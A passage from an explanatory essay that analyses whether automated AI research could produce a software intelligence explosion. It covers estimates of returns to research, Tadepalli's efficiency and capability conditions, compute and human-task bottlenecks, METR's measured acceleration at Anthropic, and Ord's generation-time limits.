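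The equation also predicts that, without duplication, each doubling will take 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last one. The table shows the resulting times if the first doubling takes four months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 3.6 months | 4 months | 4.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.4 months | 4 months | 19 months |
| Total improvement after one year | 11-fold | 8-fold | 6-fold |
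| Total improvement after two years | About 590-fold | 64-fold | 21-fold |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about 37 months. No real process would follow this series to the end, because later doublings would take less time than a single experiment and software would have to become infinitely efficient. At r = 0.8, progress never stops, but each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last.

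Like the series of shrinking gains described earlier, the three cases are hard to tell apart at first but differ widely by the end of the second year.

Duplication does not change whether progress accelerates, but it greatly affects how quickly it does. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that doubling the number of AI researchers raises the speed of progress by only about a quarter, because the researchers would duplicate some work and have to share chips for experiments. On that assumption and with r at 1.2, each doubling takes 97 percent as long as the last, and the series of doublings lasts almost ten years instead of three.

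A value of r below 1 does not rule out rapid progress either. Eth and Davidson calculate that if AI researchers first double software in one month and r is 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They say this is in the same range as how much the best AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, including gains from new hardware. Progress would eventually slow down, but only after a year of fast progress by systems that can already do AI research on their own.

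### Eighteen times as much research

Thorstad's figures on chips come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divided the growth rate of chip density by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. Between 1971 and 2014 the growth rate stayed roughly the same while research effort rose eighteenfold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

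These figures put r well above 1, even though they look like strong evidence against an explosion. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times (a roughly 16-fold increase). Dividing 21 by 4 gives an r of about 5.

Each doubling took about 15 percent more research than the one before, which compounds to a roughly eighteenfold increase over 21 doublings. Acceleration would end only if each doubling took 100 percent more research than the last, far more than chips ever required. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of r for the price of computing, about 7 for hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. They warn that both may be somewhat high.

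Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with any positive r, above or below 1, so it cannot settle whether an explosion will happen. An r of 5 for chips does not show that one will happen either, because returns to research might be much lower in AI software than they were in chip design.

### Estimates for AI software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published widely used methods for estimating r in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They estimated an r of 0.83 for computer chess, at which an intelligence explosion would fizzle out. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, and its estimates for other software ranged from 1.1 for linear programming, a method of planning under constraints, to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

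Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of programmers in the United States grew about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of around 4. They tell readers to be very skeptical of this figure. From all their evidence, they guessed that r was between 1 and 4 as long as computing power kept growing. They lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, with which researchers could not keep running larger experiments.

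Tadepalli (2026) lists the main estimates next to his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Two of them are by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
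| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general, with computing power growing | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, with several adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

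Only the range for language models both lies wholly above 1 and comes from data on a single field. Language models are also the most relevant field, since AI systems that do research will probably be built on them. But Ho and Whitfill counted only papers on language processing, and language models also use ideas from other fields. For example, the residual connection, a shortcut between layers of a neural network, became well known through image recognition. The true r is higher than their estimate if research in those other fields grew more slowly than research on language, and lower if it grew faster.

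Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the returns to AI research involved a lot of judgment. They started from Epoch AI's value for image recognition and adjusted it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value: training efficiency of image recognition | 1.4 |
| Double it, because cheaper training also lets companies train more capable models | 2.8 |
| Raise it for improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
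| Lower it, because computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Lower it, because researchers could no longer pick the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Lower it for returns that get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Changing the value used in almost any of these steps could move the result across the threshold. The first adjustment, for example, multiplies by 2 as a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of how much more productive skilled people are. Using 1.7 instead, with everything else unchanged, gives a final result of almost exactly 1.

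Davidson and Houlden present their estimates as rough. They give about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first. They expect r to keep falling as software improves, reaching zero when no further improvement is possible on the same chips. They guess that this limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can do all AI research. Even if r started at 1.2, progress would therefore accelerate only until software had improved by a few orders of magnitude.

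Their overall forecast depends on r and on the one-off speed-up that full automation would give research. They guess that software progress would immediately become about eight times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. They estimate a probability of about 60 percent that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about 20 percent that it would fit in more than ten.

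### Tadepalli's two conditions

All these estimates treat research effort as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance research centre GovAI, thinks this is implausible. The assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak model could do the work of a strong one.

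Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. He counts writing better code for the same cost as a gain in efficiency, because he assumes that doing a task better is worth the same as doing more of it.

Neither kind of progress is enough by itself. If AI can do half of the tasks and efficiency rises without limit, people still have to do the other half, and research needs both halves. Unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can make up for another.

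If capability rises but efficiency does not, the chips run the same number of AI researchers as before, spread over more tasks. Total research effort cannot exceed what people and that fixed number of AI researchers supply, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

An explosion therefore has two conditions:

- Efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- Capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here λ and β mean the same as in Jones's equation. When software improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The symbol σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. When σ is 0, extra work can't make up for missing work, and the closer σ is to 1, the less the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. In the long run, whether progress accelerates depends on the smaller return.

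Nobody can observe η, μ or β directly, but Tadepalli shows that both returns reduce to ratios of measurable growth rates. He uses six inputs.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Growth in research staff at AI companies | 2.4 times a year | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Time for METR's time horizon to double | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| Share of that growth due to software | 46 percent | 31 to 71 |
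| Share of the remaining human work that each doubling automates | 60 percent | 30 to 73 |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The first two rows are enough to calculate the efficiency returns. Efficiency grows 2.5 times a year, which is 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, and cumulative research grows 2.4 times, which is 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing.

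Capability is harder to measure, because no one has a complete list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He then estimates how working hours divide between short and long tasks, and uses this and the growth of the time horizon to estimate how fast the human share shrinks. He gets a capability return of 3.45, well above 1.

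That margin is less secure than it looks because the 60 percent in the table comes from only 15 tasks, which took skilled people between 4 and 18.5 hours. Each task also had a clear goal and automatic scoring. Research projects can take months, and the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues did badly on open-ended questions even though they managed all the engineering. If AI takes over judgment more slowly than coding, the true capability return is lower than 3.45. Tadepalli's range, from 0.60 to 8.22, includes values too low for an intelligence explosion.

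He then drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs from their ranges and checked both conditions each time.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49 percent |
| Capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not | 37 percent |
| Efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not | 7 percent |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7 percent |

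Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover what other researchers had published, not to express how likely each value is, so he says the 49 percent in the first row is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The data are also noisy and come from a period when computing power was growing. He measured staff growth from late 2022 but the fall in running costs only from April 2024 to November 2025, so his main ratio compares two different periods.

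The model also omits the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments, counting only what it takes to run them. Too little of it could stall research, so the model may overstate the chance of an explosion. But it may also understate that chance, because it treats AI with better research judgment than any human as merely more efficient, while some forecasters expect such judgment to drive an explosion. Because the model assumes that people always do some share of the tasks, it cannot describe what happens once AI does them all.

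These problems affect the comparison between the two conditions less. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws, so the efficiency condition is more likely to fail. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model, more than knowing all five other inputs would. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

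At the central estimate, cutting efficiency returns by about 6 percent would be enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, and none of the inputs is known nearly that precisely.

### Better data and larger training runs

An essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter examines the number Tadepalli most wants to know, though it mainly covers training models, not running them. The usual measure is the factor by which the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls each year. Published estimates of this factor range from about 1.1 to 300. The essay's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50.

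The estimate of r depends heavily on these numbers. If we divide by the same growth in research staff that Tadepalli used, a factor of 10 gives an r of about 2.7, and the ends of the range give 0.8 and 4.5. Many earlier estimates of r assumed a factor of only 3, so using the essay's best guess would roughly double them.

But the essay also gives two reasons to doubt that fast measured progress means high returns to research. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, have broadly similar designs. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and it is hard to believe that better algorithms account for all of that gain.

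Better data probably explains a large part. Companies used to train models on raw web text. They now filter it heavily, pay experts to write more, and have existing models generate examples of the skills they want. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities using only 3 percent of its training computation.

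Recording this as a thirtyfold improvement in software leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation lets existing abilities run on less compute, so more automated researchers can run on the same chips, but it doesn't by itself make the best models better. If much of the improvement came from people who wrote training data, counting only AI researchers as the input makes research look more productive than it was.

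However, better data could also contribute to an intelligence explosion. If AI systems can build good training exercises for their successors, they might keep making each successor better without larger training runs. The essay describes this as possible but leaves open how far it would go.

The other reason is that some innovations help mainly at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and compared them with LSTMs, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, which is closer to the scale of large commercial models, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

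Most of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Even if nobody had discovered anything else afterwards, companies would still have built larger models each year and gained more from those two changes, and an analyst would have recorded steady software progress. This source of progress would run out if the stock of chips were fixed.

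Gundlach and colleagues found that the improvements that work equally well at any scale together made AI only 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli averages this figure with three others to get his growth rate for efficiency. Each of the four would give a very different r if used alone.

| Measure of efficiency growth | r if used alone |
|---|---|
| Falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test | 1.36 |
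| Less computation to train language models to a fixed level | 1.15 |
| Less computation to train image recognition to a fixed level | 1.07 |
| Only those improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.10 |

The last figure is probably far too pessimistic when applied to an intelligence explosion. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments by five orders of magnitude, and did not test better data or the training that follows the main run. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would also start from the scale of today's large training runs, and could look for new ideas that work well at that scale. According to the essay, models had also improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation. Better data explains this more easily than scale does.

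Still, averaging the four measures in the table doesn't settle anything, because they measure different sources of progress and aren't noisy estimates of a single quantity. Only the measure for fixed hardware can show whether a software intelligence explosion would sustain itself. After weighing the faster progress against the dependence on scale, the essay's author thought an explosion less likely than before, but didn't think these limits were strong enough to rule it out.

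### How much AI already speeds up research

More direct evidence has also become available since 2026, because AI now does enough of the work at leading companies to change how fast they make progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

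Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test results, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

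METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Measured test results are still better evidence than the surveys that companies relied on earlier. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of staff about their use of AI provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR knew from its own research that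 people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the result of attributing 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4 percent even in the group's most aggressive model.

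Their forecasts focus on the superhuman AI researcher, roughly defined as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed, and the one who expected such a system soonest gave a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

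They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste (the ability to choose promising experiments) gave July or September 2027, and extending the trend in how much faster employees say they work gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. These forecasts rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

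Making progress 1.7 times as fast takes about 2.4 times as much research effort if λ is 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden assume to account for duplicated work. Lifland and colleagues likewise stress that speeding up all progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

It is not an estimate of r, though, because a laboratory that adds a large amount of AI labour will move faster whether r is 2 or 0.5. The value of r makes a difference later, when further improvement has to come from the improvements AI has already made. For now, AI is also adding research effort by taking over tasks that people used to do. The speed-up can therefore keep growing through 2027 even if r is below 1, and begin to fade only when few tasks remain to take over.

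In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. But she says superintelligence could arrive within a year only if the acceleration compounds, as it would with an r above 1 once AI does all the research.

Putting the new data straight into the earlier formula could also overstate r. If efficiency were now improving twice as fast while research staff grew at the same rate as before, Tadepalli's ratio would jump from 1.07 to more than 2. But AI did much of the extra research, so its work belongs in the denominator along with the staff's, and counting it might mean r has not risen at all. A better estimate would need to measure both how much research AI contributed and how much faster software improved, and the companies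 have published far more about the speedup.

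## Checking for inputs that AI cannot speed up

An r above 1 leads to acceleration only if adding AI researchers always produces more research. It might not if they all have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments, or for the same manager to approve them.

### How one slow step limits the whole

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of work that AI can speed up and 10 days that it can't. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, which is about five times as fast as before. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so no improvement in AI can make it more than ten times as fast. The work that AI can't speed up is a bottleneck, a step that limits how fast the whole process can go.

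The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As machines take over more tasks, the remaining tasks come to limit growth. Tadepalli arrived at his two conditions for an explosion by adapting their model to AI research.

The factor of ten assumes that the project will always need the same 10 days of slow work, but researchers might find ways to need less of it. A team that is short of chips could think harder about which experiments to run, and a team that is short of managers could send them only its best proposals. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, more of one input doesn't help at all, just as extra bakers are no use to a bakery that has run out of flour. If σ is between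 0 and 1, more of one input helps, but even an unlimited amount can't raise output above a ceiling. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can raise output to any level.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers can rarely tell in advance whether an idea will work, so they have to test it by training models, which requires chips. In a software intelligence explosion, AI could produce far more ideas and code, but a company might not have enough chips to test them.

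Tom Davidson sets out this objection and answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a formula that economists normally apply to workers and machinery, with research labour L in place of the workers and computing power K in place of the machinery:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. Today, Y, K and L all equal 1. The table shows the speed of progress relative to today when labour increases and computing power stays the same.

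| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | About 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | About 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

Epoch AI had raised the objection using an estimate of 0.7 for manufacturing in the United States. With that value, no number of AI researchers, however brilliant, could raise the pace of progress to more than about six times today's. Epoch AI argued that an explosion would then end before software became even ten times as efficient. According to Davidson, estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

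It will be hard to tell from early evidence which row of the table is right. With ten times the labour, the speeds range from 1.8 to 3.2, and a company would struggle to measure its own progress precisely enough to tell them apart. With 100,000 times the labour, they range from 2 to 316.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily substitute computing power for researchers should respond by buying far more computing power per employee, whereas a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated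 σ as the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing.

The baseline estimate was 2.58, far above 1. If this estimate is right, a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion, and the outcome would depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though computing itself got cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing, as if they could not do without the experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing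 without extra experiments, and an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, even a constant staff of human researchers would be enough to cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing power each company used for research. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The second model explains 98 percent of the variation in the data, which is not surprising because they calculated the quantity it explains from training computation, one of the model's explanatory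 variables.

The baseline model uses better data, but it may not describe research correctly. If it did, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but doing so moved σ from 2.58 to below zero. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and the pay figures for many years and companies are estimates from sources such as job advertisements.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

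The two estimates rest on different assumptions about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Davidson thinks they often can. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of possible experiments grows during an explosion even though the number of chips does not.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms do not let a company run more of these experiments, because the algorithms improve the experiments and the largest training runs in the same proportion.

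Davidson replies that if large experiments were a real bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed down. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world could run far fewer experiments of nearly that size. Yet he sees no sign of a slowdown. This is a good argument against a strict limit but a weaker one against a mild limit, because AI companies were also hiring rapidly, and the additional researchers could have made up for the lack of large experiments.

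Judging by Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers and LSTMs, a team that tested the transformer only in the smallest runs would have badly underrated it. A team that tried a few sizes, all tiny by commercial standards, could have seen that the transformer's advantage grew with size, though not how far the trend would continue.

Davidson also distrusts elasticities borrowed from the rest of the economy. Economists usually estimate them where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company would make progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one than if they were all as good as its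 median one.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks. One explanation, which Davidson takes from Charles Jones, is that businesses need years to invent ways to use a newly plentiful input well. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

Part of his case rests on his own judgment of how high the ceilings are. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would do so less than thirtyfold. They could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software the company uses. He has discussed these possibilities with AI researchers, but nobody has measured them, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply insist that the ceiling is low.

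One of the arguments Davidson gives the most weight is that AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. For example, engineers can improve a model's scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps, or have models produce training data for their successors. Davidson's reasoning is sound if one of these methods can produce large gains by itself. If each soon stops producing gains unless the underlying model also improves, research will still need the large experiments.

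Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. The limited supply of chips would then hardly affect the early stages of an explosion but could well end it later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software will be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training computation within a single year, without any new hardware. That is much more extreme than progress merely accelerating, so someone who accepts his figure could still think a milder explosion is likely.

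AI companies can now compare how much more productive their staff have become with how much faster their models improve. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos model, and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. Davidson's formula gives a ceiling barely above 2 if doubling the pace takes 40 times the labour, and about 7 if it takes five times. The measurement would have to be very accurate, though. If five times the labour made progress 2.1 times as fast rather than twice, the ceiling would be 32.

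METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast, mostly because of AI. This supports Redwood Research's side of the dispute, since Anthropic's staff are unlikely to have become 40 times as productive by October 2026. But a doubling is compatible with every ceiling in the table except perhaps the lowest, so it doesn't show how much further the pace can rise.

### Tasks that only people can do

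The same arithmetic applies to any research work that AI cannot take over. Anthropic began publishing figures on this in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

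If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and made no difference to the rest, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher because AI also helps with work that people lead. Globaia, summarising METR's findings, says the gain comes mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

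In Tadepalli's model, the tasks AI can't do limit research even if AI labour is unlimited. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research can speed up by at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Maximum speed-up at σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 percent | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 6 |
| 90 percent | 10 | About 370 |
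| 99 percent | 100 | About 130,000 |

At σ = 0, the whole gain comes from people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, everyone works on the last tenth and finishes it ten times as fast, as in the project with 10 slow days. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, plentiful AI work on the other tasks also partly makes up for the shortage of human work. With one-tenth of the tasks still left to people, the work could then go several hundred times as fast, provided there were enough computing power to run the AI workers.

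A few remaining human tasks are therefore a serious obstacle only if nothing else can make up for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the tasks its staff still do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

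Code written at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how large this difference is. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors there merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming that a line of code was still worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling.

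Judging ideas and deciding whether to release a system are different kinds of bottleneck. Better models might learn to judge ideas, and a company could then hand that work over to them. The decision to release a system could stay with people even if AI would make it well, because the company or the law requires it. In Chalmers's terms, a company that delays AI work to get human approval that isn't technically necessary is limited by motivation rather than ability.

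### How short a generation can get

A required approval also takes time. If every new model needs a month of human review, the generation time cannot fall below a month, however quickly AI does the rest.

Other steps have minimum times for technical reasons. Ord describes feedback loops of very different lengths: an AI agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, designing a better main training run takes months, and designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest circuits on chips, takes decades. The fastest loops cannot replace the slow ones, because each fast loop changes only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffolding would probably soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

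Many models of an intelligence explosion leave these delays out. They treat improvement as continuous, as though each gain immediately began to produce the next. In such models, growth that speeds up in the usual way reaches infinity by a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord replaces the continuous process with separate generations and proves that a singularity then requires two things:

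- The generation times, added together, come to a finite total.
- The gains, added together, grow without limit.

Large gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Suppose the nth generation takes two years divided by n, so the times are two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on. These times approach zero, but their total grows without limit. Only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date, so there is no singularity even if the gains are enormous. If we instead divide the two years by n raised to the power 1.01, the times are almost the same at first, but infinitely many generations fit into about 201 years, so a singularity is possible.

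In Solomonoff's speed explosion, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. This meets both conditions, so chip speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to start making a new chip.

| Time since the start | Chip speed with no minimum | Chip speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
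| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | | 512 |
| 10 years | | About 540 million |

The minimum has no effect for the first three and three-quarter years. After that, the speed doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold annual increase. There is no singularity, but growth is still extremely fast. If chip speed had kept doubling every two years, the chips would be only 32 times as fast after ten years.

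Three months is an optimistic minimum for a generation of chips. Ord notes that Solomonoff's example also ignores the rising cost of each doubling and the limits set by physics. If each generation took at least a year, the same process would settle at one doubling a year. Software generations can be much shorter, so the minimum might be weeks in an explosion driven by software and years in one driven by chips.

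Growth settles at a constant rate in this example because each generation brings exactly one doubling. If each generation brings a larger gain than the last, growth can keep accelerating even though the generation time stays the same. Ord imagines an AI system that improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If this pattern continued, the system's ability would remain finite at every date, so it would never reach a singularity, even though someone who saw these gains might expect one.

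A minimum generation time therefore rules out a mathematical singularity but not an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument depends on whether the minimum is short enough for AI++ to arrive within decades. Ord suggests that it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

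### Where an explosion could level off

A process with fast generations can still run out of room for improvement. Ord lists six ceilings, including the limits on chips, neural networks and training data mentioned earlier.

| Ceiling | Why improvement would stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world, loses games that are stacked against it, and cannot predict some chaotic systems |
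| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best way to use the same computing power |
| Training data | The available data lacks much of what a system would need to learn, especially things that people do not put into words |
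| The first system | Weaknesses in the AI that starts the process may stop it before it reaches any of the other ceilings |

The first two would leave plenty of room for AI++. Any of the others might stop an explosion not far above the human level, at least until AI systems moved to a new kind of chip or algorithm. Moving to a new kind of chip could take decades.

Training data could also limit some abilities more than others. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord thinks performance on other tasks may level off, even with unlimited computing power. An explosion would then face the correlation obstacle.

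### Which constraints AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about whether AI would automate their field. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Sixteen of the 25 named possible constraints on the way to autonomous AI research. Computing power came up most often, in 11 interviews, and data came up in five.

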